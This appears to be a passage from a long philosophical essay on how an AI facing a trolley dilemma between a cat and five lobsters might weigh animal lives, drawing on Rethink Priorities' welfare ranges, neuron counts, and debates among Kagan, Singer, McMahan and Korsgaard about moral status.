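If the list of beings to count includes ants, the policy still has to specify whether each ant or each colony counts as one. Biologists sometimes treat an ant colony as a "superorganism", in which each ant works like a cell in a single body. Suppose a trolley is heading for a nest of 5,000 ants, and pulling the lever would send it over two cats instead. An AI that saves the greater number would pull the lever if each ant counts as one, but not if the whole colony does.

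| What counts as one | The nest | The cats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ant | 5,000 | 2 | Pull: save the nest |
| Each colony | 1 | 2 | Do not pull: save the cats |

The same animals die under either way of counting, but the verdict reverses.

Evidence about individual ants could help decide whether to count each ant or the whole colony. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, reasoned that members of a superorganism might respond less to injury because they often sacrifice themselves for the colony. They amputated one foot from some black garden ants, burned one foot of others and only handled a third group, then put all of them on a slowly warming hot plate. Four days after the injury, the amputees sped up at 36°C and the uninjured ants at 38°C. In mammals, such sensitivity to normally harmless heat can be a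 sign of lasting pain. Results for the burned ants were mixed, as they sped up only at 40°C but began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants did.

This is some reason to count ants one by one, but not a strong one, because even jellyfish can become more sensitive after a harmful stimulus. Vorjans and colleagues point out that fruit flies need their heads to show the heightened escape response, which suggests that the brain is involved. None of this shows whether a colony could have experiences beyond those of its ants.

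Siphonophores, such as the Portuguese man o' war, are harder to divide into individuals. A man o' war looks like one jellyfish but consists of many small bodies, called zooids, that specialize in catching prey, digesting it or reproducing. Each zooid resembles a complete animal in related species, yet they all grow from one fertilized egg and cannot survive alone. Counting each fertilized egg as one individual would make the man o' war one animal, but it would also make a pair of identical twins one person.

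If the purpose is to count sentient beings, it seems better to count subjects, meaning centers of experience. But it can be unclear how many subjects a single human brain contains. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves connecting the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, such a patient says he has seen nothing when a picture appears on his left, while his left hand picks out the matching object. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits these patients. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two such patients could use either hand to point out objects anywhere in their field of view, which suggests that each had one mind. If each patient had two minds, a policy of saving the most subjects would require saving one such patient rather than one ordinary person.

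Octopuses raise a similar possibility, since about half of their neurons are in their arms, and some philosophers have asked whether the arms might have experiences of their own. Others have proposed that ordinary brains contain many subjects, perhaps more in larger brains. There is little evidence for this, but if the number of subjects rose in proportion to neurons, the cat in Agarwal's case would contain far more subjects than the five lobsters, because a cat has hundreds of millions of neurons and a lobster has roughly a hundred thousand. The head count would then favor the cat and give the same answers as a count weighted by neurons.

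Digital minds would add a further problem, if any were sentient. In a passage from *The Moral Circle* (2025) published by Literary Hub, the philosopher Jeff Sebo imagines a rescue center that must choose between elephants and ants, half of them made of silicon. Because software can be copied, a thousand computers could run the same mind through exactly the same experiences, and there could be a thousand subjects or only one. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that duplicating a brain duplicates the experience. If he is right, anyone with enough computers could make enough copies to outnumber any other group. If identical copies count only once, deleting 999 of the thousand loses no lives, but as soon as their experiences differ slightly, the same deletion loses 999.

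### What one life measures

One life can also be much shorter or less developed than another. A lobster hatches as a larva less than a centimeter long, and most larvae die young. If larvae are counted, a day-old larva counts as much as an adult, so 10,000 newly hatched larvae count for more than a cat or a town of 9,000 people.

The 2022 Act does not specify a life stage, but some older British laws do. According to the Animal Sentience Committee, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 excludes foetuses and larvae. The law on animal experiments protects mammals, birds and reptiles once they are two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation, and fish once they can feed independently. A head count based on these rules would create another jump, because the same animal would go from uncounted to counted from one day to the next.

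Since everyone dies eventually, saving a life means extending it, so a policy could count years gained instead of lives. Suppose the cat has five years left and each of the five lobsters would live another twenty in the sea. Saving the lobsters then gains 100 life-years and saving the cat gains 5, so this policy favors the lobsters by a wider margin than a head count does. But if the lobsters are in a restaurant tank and the chef plans to cook them tomorrow, saving all five gains only about five days in total. The policy then favors the cat, while a head count still favors the lobsters.

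Counting life-years has awkward results among humans too. If a rescuer can save either one 20-year-old with 60 years left or three 80-year-olds with eight years each, counting years favors the young person by 60 to 24. Many people would find this unfair to the three, perhaps because they think each person has an equal claim to be rescued, however long they have left. Counting lives fits that view, but counting years fits better if death is bad because of the future it takes away.

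Even then, a year is only a rough measure of what an animal loses. Sebo notes that an elephant can live far longer than an ant and so may have more happiness and suffering in its lifetime. But he adds that some brains perform more operations per second than others and might fit more experience into the same time. Counting life-years could therefore undervalue a short-lived animal with a fast brain. Counting welfare directly would avoid this problem, but it requires estimating how much a cat and a lobster can each enjoy or suffer, and there is no reason to expect the two amounts to be equal.

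## How a species is given a weight

The most detailed attempt to estimate how much different animals can enjoy or suffer is the Moral Weight Project of Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and funders. Its researchers did most of the work between May 2021 and October 2022, under the philosopher Bob Fischer. Fischer (2023) published figures for 11 farmed species in *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* and later edited a book about the project, *Weighing animal welfare* (2024). The project was meant to help donors compare benefits to different species, such as treating sick people and getting hens out of cages.

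### Welfare ranges

The project assumes hedonism, the view that an individual's welfare depends only on how good or bad its experiences feel. It also assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, which some philosophers dispute. Given both assumptions, a pig can have more moral weight than a crayfish only if it can have more welfare. Rethink Priorities divides this capacity into two parts:

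capacity for welfare = welfare range × lifespan.

A pig's welfare range might run from full health on a farm sanctuary down to a botched slaughter. The top of the human range is the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably lower than the most intense pleasure a person could feel.

The project gives an example in which a hen's range is a tenth of a human's, so if the human range runs from −50 to 50, the hen's runs from −5 to 5. Suppose a year in a conventional cage puts the average hen halfway down the negative part of her range, at −2.5, and a year in a cage-free system puts her a quarter of the way down, at −1.25. Moving her to the cage-free system then gains 1.25 points for that year. A year of healthy human life is worth 50 points, so the gain is 2.5% of that. Forty hens would have to spend a year out of cages to gain as much as one person gains from an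 extra year of healthy life.

The example treats the best and worst states as equally far from zero, which may be wrong. If the hen's range ran from −9 to 1, it would be just as long, but the same improvement would be worth 2.25 points instead of 1.25. Saving her life would be worth much less, because she could gain at most 1 point a year instead of 5. Animals of two species with the same welfare range could therefore lose very different amounts by dying.

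### From traits to numbers

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly. In people, researchers infer it from behavior, bodily changes and what people say, but animals can't describe their feelings. The project therefore started from theories about what feelings do for an animal. Feelings may signal how good or bad something is for its survival, let it compare options on a common scale, or help it learn. The team looked for traits connected with these functions, such as parental care, anxiety-like behavior and reversal learning (the ability to stop responding to something that used to bring a reward).

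For each species and trait, reviewers searched the scientific literature and chose one of five answers: "likely no", "lean no", "unknown", "lean yes" or "likely yes". When nobody had studied the trait in that species, they looked at related species. The answers required some judgment. At first, honeybees got a "lean yes" and pigs a "lean no" for transitive inference, which means working out that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Rethink Priorities found that researchers had held the two animals to different standards, and changed the pigs' answer to "lean yes".

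A simulation turned the answers into numbers. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes the procedure, which the team repeated 10,000 times for each species:

1. For each trait, draw a probability from the range that the answer stands for. "Likely yes", for example, stands for 75% to 100%. Then decide at random, using that probability, whether the animal has the trait. Treat every "unknown" as absent.
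2. Add up the traits the animal has. The ones that the team felt confident about count five times as much as the others.
3. Apply a formula to the animal's total, and the same formula to a human's total. Humans are assumed to have every trait.
4. Divide the animal's score by the human's score.
5. Adjust the result for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than humans do.
6. Multiply by the probability that the animal is sentient.

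The formula in the third step differs from model to model. Suppose there are ten traits, and the team is confident about two of them. A human scores 18, and an animal with one of the confident traits and four of the others scores 9. A model that divides the animal's total by the human's gives the animal a welfare range of 0.5. A model that cubes both totals before dividing gives it 0.125.

One of the project's models divides an animal's score for traits involving feeling by its score for traits involving thought, on the theory that understanding a situation can soften a bad experience. A dog that sees its owner packing a suitcase, for example, can't reassure itself that the owner will be back on Sunday. This model can give animals larger ranges than humans. The published figures combine eight such models with a ninth that uses only the number of neurons, all weighted equally.

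The adjustment for time uses how fast a light must flash before it looks steady. Some animals can still see flicker at speeds where humans see a constant light, so they might fit more experience into a second. The team estimated a 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in a way that matters morally, and a 40% chance that flicker vision roughly tracks the difference, which together give a 28% chance that this measure matters.

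The team based each animal's probability of sentience on three researchers' earlier estimates. It raised the probability for animals with more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans have, and lowered it for animals with fewer. The median result was 97% for pigs and 33% for crayfish. Carp and salmon had no earlier estimates, so the team used the ones for crabs, and both fish also ended up at 33%. This probably helps explain why bees rank above salmon in the final results, a ranking that Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible.

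The table gives the results as fractions of a human's welfare range, reduced to account for doubt about sentience. Nine in ten simulated results fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
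| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A pig's welfare range could be as small as 0.005 times a human's or as large as 1.031 times a human's, and most of this uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. The low figure comes from the neuron model, and when Duffy leaves that model out, the 5th percentile for pigs rises to 0.199. The high figure comes from the model in which thought softens feeling. These intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated on the assumption that the project's general method is right.

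Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* points out that the broad ranking of species stayed the same across the models. That is reassuring, although most of the models reuse the same list of traits, so they aren't independent tests. The neuron model's results differ from the rest in places. It gives a silkworm ten times the range of a crayfish, while the combined median for a crayfish is 19 times that for a silkworm.

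Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and puts more trust in a few broad claims. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the vertebrates in the table have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. It is 60% confident that the invertebrates have welfare ranges within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates'. The second claim would hold whether a crayfish had the same welfare range as a pig or a hundredth of it.

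### Moments and lives

A welfare range compares the intensity of experiences at a single moment, so comparing whole lives also requires their length. If an animal has half a human's range and lives for 10 years, while a human lives for 80, the human has 16 times the animal's capacity for welfare over a lifetime. For this reason, Rethink Priorities rejects the idea that the median for chickens means one person is worth about three chickens.

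An animal's capacity alone doesn't determine how much it gains from being rescued, which also depends on how many years it has left and how well it would live. Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, propose a unit that covers both length and quality of life. Health economists already use such a unit for humans, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in perfect health. If people would on average give up three months of healthy life to avoid living with a broken femur for a year, a year with a broken femur is worth 0.75 QALYs.

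Animals cannot answer such a survey. One proposed animal QALY instead scores an animal's life against the Five Freedoms and adds up the scores over time. The Five Freedoms are a widely used list that includes freedom from hunger, fear and pain. Multiplying the total by the species' capacity relative to a human's converts it into human QALYs. Governments already price these, and one US government figure is $580,000 per QALY. With the medians in the table as conversion rates, a perfect year would be worth about $300,000 for a pig and $22,000 for a crayfish.

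Budolfson and colleagues acknowledge that the Five Freedoms only cover things that can go wrong. A life without hunger, fear or pain gets the top score even if it has no pleasure. This is a serious gap when the choice is about saving lives, because the pleasure an animal would have had is much of what it loses by dying.

### The cat and the lobsters

The project did not study cats or lobsters. A pig can stand in for the cat, since both are mammals, and a crayfish for the lobster, since the two are close relatives. The results below are no more reliable than these rough substitutions.

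At the median weights, five lobsters add up to 0.19, using the figure for crayfish, and the cat has 0.515, using the figure for pigs. A weighted count would therefore favor leaving the lever alone and sparing the cat. The break-even point is about 13.6 lobsters, so at least fourteen would have to be on the track to justify killing the cat.

If the policy also counts the years each animal has left, the five lobsters outweigh the cat when each has more than about 2.7 times as many years left as the cat. That could easily happen, since pet cats commonly live for 12 to 15 years and biologists think large lobsters can be several decades old, although a lobster's age is hard to determine. In the earlier example, the cat has five years left and each lobster would live another twenty in the sea, so the lobsters' total is 5 × 20 × 0.038, or 3.8, and the cat's is 5 × 0.515, or about 2.6.

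Quality of life can reverse the result again. Suppose the cat's remaining years would be 80% as good as a cat's life can be, and the lobsters' years in the sea only 50% as good as a lobster's can be, though nobody knows the right percentage for a wild lobster. The cat's total then falls to 2.06 and the lobsters' to 1.9, which puts the cat slightly ahead.

The choice of average matters as well. Duffy's document lists means alongside the medians, and on means the lobsters win even without counting years.

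| Figures used | One pig | Five crayfish | Crayfish equal to one pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, all nine models | 0.515 | 0.19 | 13.6 |
| Means, all nine models | 0.484 | 0.595 | 4.1 |
| Medians, without the neuron model | 0.565 | 0.285 | 9.9 |
| Means, without the neuron model | 0.548 | 0.685 | 4.0 |

(Duffy's own medians differ slightly from the published ones, with 0.035 instead of 0.038 for crayfish, so the means may come from a different run of the simulation. The gap is too small to change any of the verdicts.)

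The median is the middle result when all the simulated results are put in order, so the size of the highest results affects the mean but not the median. Most of the results for crayfish are close to zero, but a minority are large, which pull the mean up to about three times the median. The results for pigs are more evenly spread, and their mean is slightly below their median. The same research would therefore lead a machine to save the cat if its designer used the medians, but the lobsters if the designer used the means.

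Much of the difference between pigs and crayfish comes from doubt about whether crayfish feel anything. The mean probability of sentience is 0.925 for pigs and 0.453 for crayfish. Dividing each animal's mean welfare range by this probability gives roughly what the models imply if both animals are sentient, about 0.52 for a pig and 0.26 for a crayfish. The method is approximate because some traits affect both the probability and the welfare range. If crayfish were as likely as pigs to be sentient, about two crayfish would equal one pig. Rethink Priorities thinks there is no good argument for putting the probability below 1% for any of the invertebrates it studied. At 1%, it would take more than 180 crayfish to equal one pig.

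Birch and colleagues' review, which recommended that British law treat all decapods as sentient, could therefore matter more to this case than any refinement of the welfare ranges. But the recommendation can't be read as a probability of sentience, because Parliament can sensibly protect an animal that has only a moderate chance of being sentient.

### Counting neurons

Counting neurons is a much simpler way to get a weight. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Commonly quoted figures are about 760 million for a cat and 100,000 for a lobster, though estimates for cats vary. If weight is proportional to neurons, a cat has about 1/113 the weight of a human, and 7,600 lobsters equal one cat. The project's neuron model gives a similar ratio, about 5,350 crayfish to a pig.

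Budolfson and Spears, in *Optimal climate policy including animal welfare, and methods for quantifying animal wellbeing*, turned this idea into a more general method. They argue by analogy with economics. Economists can't observe people's wellbeing either, so they estimate it from how much people consume, using a formula in which each extra dollar adds less than the last. Budolfson and Spears do the same with neurons. If an animal has *n* neurons, its potential for wellbeing relative to a human's is

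(*n* / 86 billion)^ψ.

A species' total is the potential of one animal, multiplied by the fraction of that potential the average animal achieves and by the number of animals. The exponent ψ (psi) sets how steeply potential falls as brains get smaller. When ψ is 1, potential is proportional to the number of neurons. When ψ is 2, an animal with a tenth as many neurons has a hundredth of the potential. One cat then equals about 58 million lobsters, and one human equals about 12,800 cats. When ψ is 0, every animal with neurons has the same potential, which brings back the head count.

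Budolfson and Spears recommend testing a decision with several values, including some that give no weight to insects, or to both insects and fish. They tried this on DICE, an economic model that the US government has used in estimating the cost of carbon emissions. Based on informal conversations with ecologists, they assumed that four degrees of warming would reduce the number of mammals and birds by 20% and increase the number of insects by 20%. They used figures of ten quintillion insects in the world and an average of 100,000 neurons per insect.

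With ψ at 1, those insects have as much potential as about 12 trillion people, 1,600 times the human population, and can dominate the calculation. Raising ψ to 2 reduces this to the potential of about 14 million people, too few to dominate it. Budolfson and Spears found that the best climate policy depended more on the value given to animals than on any other factor that they knew of, including the discount rate. They suggest that ordinary intuition may support a ψ of about 2, but this is close to choosing the exponent because of the answers it gives.

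The main objection to counting neurons is that many of them may have nothing to do with feeling. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. If weights were proportional to neurons, a machine would have to save one elephant rather than two people. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. Rethink Priorities gives neuron counts only a ninth of the total weight, and describes this as a compromise with people who trust neuron counts more. It adds that some ways of using them would make invertebrates' welfare ranges larger.

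### Criticism of the project

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (June 2026), James Brobin calls the project the most comprehensive of its kind but thinks that people place far too much confidence in its numbers. Fischer replied to the critique. The version Brobin describes has three models, which appear to be those of the later book. An equality model gives every species the same welfare range, a neurophysiological model uses neuron counts and densities, and a simple additive model counts 48 behavioral traits. The book gives them weights of 10%, 30% and 60% respectively. The 2023 figures left out the equality model, partly because critics could have said that it biased the results in favor of animals.

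The additive model records whether an animal has a trait but not how much of it. For example, Brobin notes that shrimp and bonobos both count as "social", although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Rethink Priorities had already acknowledged this limitation. Researchers could measure some traits more finely, for instance by counting how many attempts an animal needs to learn that a reward has moved. But Rethink Priorities saw no way to measure how much more parental care a human gives than a chicken without building in a bias towards humans.

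Since an "unknown" counts as absent, an animal can get a low figure because few scientists have studied it. This could affect lobsters and crayfish more than cats or pigs. Fischer replied to Brobin that correcting for missing research would raise the figures for some animals, such as fish and flies, while accounting for the degree to which animals have each trait would lower some figures. He added that nobody knows how the two corrections would balance. The shortage of published negative results could also make the figures too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify reducing its estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

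Brobin suspects that a list of 5,000 traits would give quite different results from a list of 48, because cognitively sophisticated animals probably have many more narrow abilities. This seems a serious problem for the additive model. Splitting "learning" into ten kinds would widen the gap between a pig and a crayfish if the crayfish has only two of them, even though neither animal had changed. It is also unclear whether every trait makes feelings more intense. Anxiety, for example, might crowd out other feelings without making the worst moment any worse. Rethink Priorities replies that it had no independent way to check which traits matter, so it preferred to include too many.

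**Hedonism.** Many philosophers think a good life involves more than pleasant experiences. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* considers a view on which friendship, knowledge, autonomy and meaningful work also contribute to welfare. If animals can't have these goods, the human range gets longer while theirs stay the same. Rethink Priorities thinks this would reduce its animal estimates by about two-thirds at most, because pleasure and pain still matter a lot on most such views. A two-thirds cut would lower a pig's median to about 0.17. Someone who thought pleasure and pain made up only a tenth of human welfare would have to reduce the estimates by 90%.

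Rejecting hedonism makes less difference to the comparison between the cat and the lobsters. If neither animal has any of the additional goods, both weights fall by the same proportion and the exchange rate stays at 13.6. The cat's relative weight rises only if it has something besides pleasure that lobsters lack, perhaps a bond with its owner.

**The shape of the formula.** Brobin's last objection is that someone could reasonably apply a logarithm or an exponential to the scores, which would transform the results. A comment by Vasco Grilo under Brobin's essay shows how much such choices matter. Grilo found that the book's estimates closely follow a formula like Budolfson and Spears's with an exponent of only 0.188. With that exponent and the neuron counts above, one cat equals about 5.4 lobsters, so it slightly outweighs the five on the track. If the cat has 250 million neurons, which is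 Budolfson and Spears's average for a mammal, it equals about 4.4 lobsters, and the five outweigh it. With an exponent of 1, one cat equals thousands of lobsters under either count.

Fischer agreed with all of Brobin's criticisms and wrote that he had "never taken the precise numbers all that seriously". On the page for *Weighing Animal Welfare*, he describes the book's results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". He called the models toys that make sense only alongside a more general argument. If hedonism is true, he thinks, differences between species are likely to be small, because most of what sets humans apart adds variety to their experiences rather than intensity. He therefore thinks researchers should start by assuming that animals are similar and ask for evidence of any difference. He added that having low confidence in his estimates doesn't justify high confidence in anyone else's.

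That last point is fair, and it applies to people who are sure that a lobster counts for almost nothing. The starting assumption is more doubtful, because not knowing how a lobster's pain compares with a cat's doesn't make the two likely to be similar. A person could just as reasonably decline to give any figure.

The disagreement partly depends on what makes a pain intense. If intensity is a physical quantity, like electric charge, a brain with 100,000 neurons probably can't produce much of it. But if a pain is intense because it takes over an animal's attention and keeps it from doing anything else, a small brain could produce pain as intense as a large one could. Five lobsters would probably count for far less than a cat on the first view, but they could easily outweigh it on the second, if lobsters feel anything at all.

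## Whether animals have a lower moral status than people

A cat could count for more than a lobster for either of two reasons. It might lose more by dying, because it can feel more or has more good years ahead of it. Or an equal loss might matter more when it happens to a cat, because cats have a higher moral status. Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges concern only the size of the loss, and the project assumed that status makes no difference. A formula with room for both is

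moral weight = size of the loss × status.

Suppose a lobster loses a tenth as much as a cat does by dying. If the two have the same moral status, the deaths of ten lobsters are as bad as the death of one cat, but if a lobster has half the cat's status, it takes twenty.

### Equal interests

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) makes the best-known case for giving animals the same moral status as people, arguing for equal consideration of interests. Literary Hub's extract from Jeff Sebo's book explains the principle with an elephant and an ant. If both have an equally strong interest in avoiding some pain, the pain matters equally in both. But the elephant may be able to suffer more intensely and for longer. If so, its interest is stronger, and a rescuer can prioritize the elephant without discriminating against the ant.

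Singer thinks some lives are more valuable than others. He argued that a being with plans for its future loses more by dying than one without them, so killing a person usually does more harm than killing a mouse.

Sebo also describes a view on which all lives have equal weight, because an ant's life can be judged only by the standards of ants and an elephant's only by the standards of elephants. This view gives only weak support to counting lives by number, because without a common scale nobody can say whether the two lives are worth the same or one is worth more.

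Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, rejects Singer's position, which he calls unitarianism because it gives everyone who counts morally the same status. Unitarians can hold different moral theories. A utilitarian one adds up the pleasures and pains of mice and people together, while one who believes in rights gives a mouse the same right against harm as a person. Kagan grants that unitarianism is convenient, because a moral theory that works for people then applies to animals without further work.

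### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan argues that the features that make a being matter, such as the capacity for welfare and the ability to pursue goals, come in degrees, and that a being with more of these features should count for more unless something prevents it. He concludes that people have a higher status than animals, and that some animals have a higher status than others. He still calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and does not mean his view to excuse farms and laboratories.

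Kagan's book adds an argument from fairness, which Sebo summarizes in his review *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*. Many people think that help should go first to those who are worse off. Even a mouse with an excellent life probably has less welfare than most people, so if mice and people have the same status, the mouse should usually get help first. Kagan finds this implausible and proposes multiplying each individual's welfare by its status.

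A unitarian could accept the result about the mouse or stop giving priority to the worse off. Sebo, a unitarian, mainly distrusts the intuition, because people underestimate what animals can do and have a motive to rank them low. If they ranked animals higher, they would have to change almost everything about how they live. Kagan could try to correct for this bias by rounding animals' moral status up, but Sebo replies that the same bias would affect how far Kagan rounded. Sebo's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show what an unbiased person would think about the mouse.

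The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that Kagan counts the capacity for welfare twice, once in working out how much an animal has at stake and again in deciding how much its interests count. By Rethink Priorities' median estimates of that capacity, about 13.6 lobsters equal one cat. If status is proportional to the same capacity, the ratio is squared, and one cat equals about 184 lobsters. Kagan can answer that status also depends on agency, but animals with more agency probably tend to have a greater capacity for welfare too.

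The case for giving animals a lower moral status than people is stronger for killing than for pain. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, compares killing a cow that would otherwise live contentedly for ten years with killing a person, without her consent, who would otherwise live less contentedly for one more week. He suspects that most people think killing the person is worse, although the cow loses far more. Using the pig's median for the cow, the cow's ten good years are worth about 5.15 years of healthy human life, and the person's week is worth at most 0.02 years. Similarly, murdering a dying patient hardly seems a minor crime compared with murdering a healthy one, although the dying patient loses much less. The wrongness of killing must therefore depend on something besides how much the victim loses.

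McMahan finds it harder to believe that a cow's physical pain matters less than the same pain in a person. To test the idea, he imagines "unconnected individuals", which feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires or expectations. He argues that killing one painlessly would not harm it and that replacing it with an exact duplicate would make no difference, but that its pain would still be bad. He suggests that a person's status might multiply the reason to prevent her pain. With a multiplier of 2, preventing 90 units of a person's pain would count as 180 and take priority over preventing 100 units of an unconnected individual's pain.

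If lobsters were like this, a policy could give no weight to a lobster's life but a good deal to its pain. Saving five lobsters from instant death would then be no reason to kill a cat, but boiling lobsters alive would still be wrong. Real lobsters are probably not quite so disconnected, because Birch and colleagues found some evidence that lobsters learn to associate harm with other things.

### People with different capacities

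If moral status rises with mental capacity, people with greater capacities should have a higher status than other people, which most people reject. Unitarians have a similar problem, because people also differ in how much they can enjoy and how long they have left to live. Rethink Priorities avoided it by comparing animals with an average person, but an AI that estimated each individual's losses would rank the people on the tracks.

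One reply is that status stops rising once a being's relevant capacities reach a threshold. John Rawls compared this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even if some are nearer the center. The reply works for most adults, but newborns and people with severe cognitive impairments may fall below the threshold. Lowering it far enough to include them would probably include pigs and dogs as well. Kagan also asks why small differences in capacity should stop mattering at the level where ordinary humans happen to be, if they matter everywhere else.

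He prefers a hierarchy with a few broad levels, which he calls limited hierarchy. His illustration puts persons at the top, followed by dolphins, whales, squid and great apes; then dogs, pigs and parrots; then rabbits, cows and squirrels; then other birds, fish and reptiles; and finally insects and spiders. He doesn't mention lobsters. A cat presumably belongs near the dogs.

The levels are broad because Kagan thinks moral rules should suit the agents who have to follow them. People given a hundred levels would often put animals on the wrong one, so he expects the best rules to have about half a dozen. All ordinary human adults would share one level, and so have equal status even though their capacities differ.

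This defense of equality depends on the limits of whoever applies the rule. Kagan accepts that agents with better judgment could use more levels of moral status, though he doubts that humans could manage many more. A machine might apply a thousand without confusion. If it could also measure capacities accurately, his argument would no longer give it a reason to treat people as equals. A designer could still insist on equality because people would have to understand and trust the machine's decisions, or because its measurements would be unreliable. These are good practical reasons, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks people really are equal.

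**What is typical of the species.** A person who cannot reason still belongs to a species whose members normally can, and some philosophers think this is enough for full human status. Kagan tests this idea by imagining a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and becomes a person, who writes poetry and discusses his plans for next summer. If status depended on what is typical of a species, he would still have the status of a dog. Kagan thinks he should have the same status as a human, which seems right. But if unusual abilities can raise an individual's status above what is typical of its species, it is hard to see why unusual impairments could never lower it. Species is still a useful rule of thumb, since we can't assess every animal individually.

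**What someone could have been.** Kagan accepts that people with the most severe impairments may have a lower status, but he thinks many of them still have a higher status than animals with similar abilities, because they could have been persons if their development had gone differently. He calls this "modal personhood".

David DeGrazia compares this to a missed field goal, which scores nothing even if the kicker might have made it. He also imagines two impaired infants, only one of whom might have been a person, and doubts that this infant should count for more. In a passage BioEdge quotes, he allows that people can rationally regret what the child has missed, but he doesn't think their regret gives the child a higher status.

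McMahan argues in *On ‘Modal Personism’* that Kagan's definition would give some infants born without most of their brains a higher status than healthy newborns, which nobody believes they have. The definition covers only those who could have been persons but can no longer become persons, and healthy newborns are on their way to becoming persons. Kagan could widen the definition to include potential persons, but a foetus close to birth might then have a higher status than a severely impaired adult. A dog would also qualify if gene therapy could gradually turn it into a person, so the category would no longer include only humans.

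Each of these replies gives some humans a lower status than others, gives some animals the same status as humans, or relies on a fact that seems irrelevant. The remaining option is to base human equality on being human.

### Loyalty to humans

Bernard Williams defended partiality to humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought that "he's a human being" is an ordinary reason for helping somebody, whatever that person's abilities. He didn't claim that humans are important to the universe, and he thought the reason didn't require it. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" was the right question to ask a human who felt bound by impartiality to help the aliens.

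More recent humanists make a similar point without using aliens as an example. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, compares belonging to humanity with belonging to a family. Parents don't accept a child into the family because she has shown that she can reason.

Species membership explains human equality more simply than capacities do, because being human is not a matter of degree. One objection is that racists also appeal to loyalty to their group. Williams replied that racists usually cite supposed facts about other people's abilities, while being human works as a reason by itself. This reply is not very reassuring, because a prejudice is no fairer when people hold it without trying to justify it.

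Loyalty also differs from a moral weight. A father may save his own child before a stranger's without thinking that his child's life is worth more, and he can't expect the stranger to agree with his choice. Humans also can't cite loyalty as a reason to prefer a cat to a lobster, unless they extend it to pets. An AI is not human, so it has no fellow humans to be loyal to. Its designers could program it to favor people, but that would reflect the designers' loyalty rather than the AI's.

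### Important to whom?

Christine Korsgaard shares Williams's doubts about a cosmic ranking but develops them differently. In *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), she calls goodness and importance "tethered", meaning that whatever is good is good for someone and whatever is important is important to someone. A woman's life is important to her and a cat's life is important to the cat, but nobody can judge from outside every point of view which matters more.

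Korsgaard describes one possible exception in *Animal Selves and the Good*. She says that humans would be more important than the other animals if what is good for humans were also best from the other animals' point of view. That would make sense if the whole world existed for the sake of people, an idea she regards as a leftover from religion.

Korsgaard can still explain why a rescuer might save a person before an animal. Learning, friendships and projects connect the parts of a life, and some creatures have more of these connections. To the extent that dying means losing oneself, a creature with less of a continuing self has less to lose. Its death would matter less because it would matter less to the creature, though she says in a footnote that she is ambivalent about this conclusion. A rescuer could use the same reasoning to choose a cat over a single lobster.

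Five lobsters are a harder case for her. She says in another footnote that her view rules out adding up what is good for different creatures, because the sum need not be good for anyone. Taurek made much the same point when he asked for whom the larger loss was worse. If they are right, neither a head count nor a weighted count measures anything, and an AI would need some other way to choose between groups.

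### Killing and letting die

The player in Agarwal's case also has to kill one animal to save the others, and that might matter. For example, a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients and let a sixth die, but a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with an example of two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. But Jones has a wicked motive and could easily save his cousin, so the example does not account for the case of the surgeon, whose motives are excellent.

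In philosophy, a constraint is a rule against harming some individuals for the greater good. Most voters in Agarwal's game evidently thought no constraint stopped them from turning the trolley onto one person to save five. A common explanation is that the surgeon uses the visitor, while the player doesn't use the man on the side track, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard presents Kant's view that treating someone as a mere means is using her in a way she could not possibly consent to.

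Kant did not extend this protection to animals, but some of his followers do. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* uses his philosophy to argue that painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals are wrong. But a rule against using animals would not protect the cat on the side track in Agarwal's case, because the player doesn't need the cat's death to save the lobsters. The rule would only forbid throwing the cat in front of the trolley. Protecting the cat on the side track would take a stricter rule against killing it at all.

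### Constraints for animals

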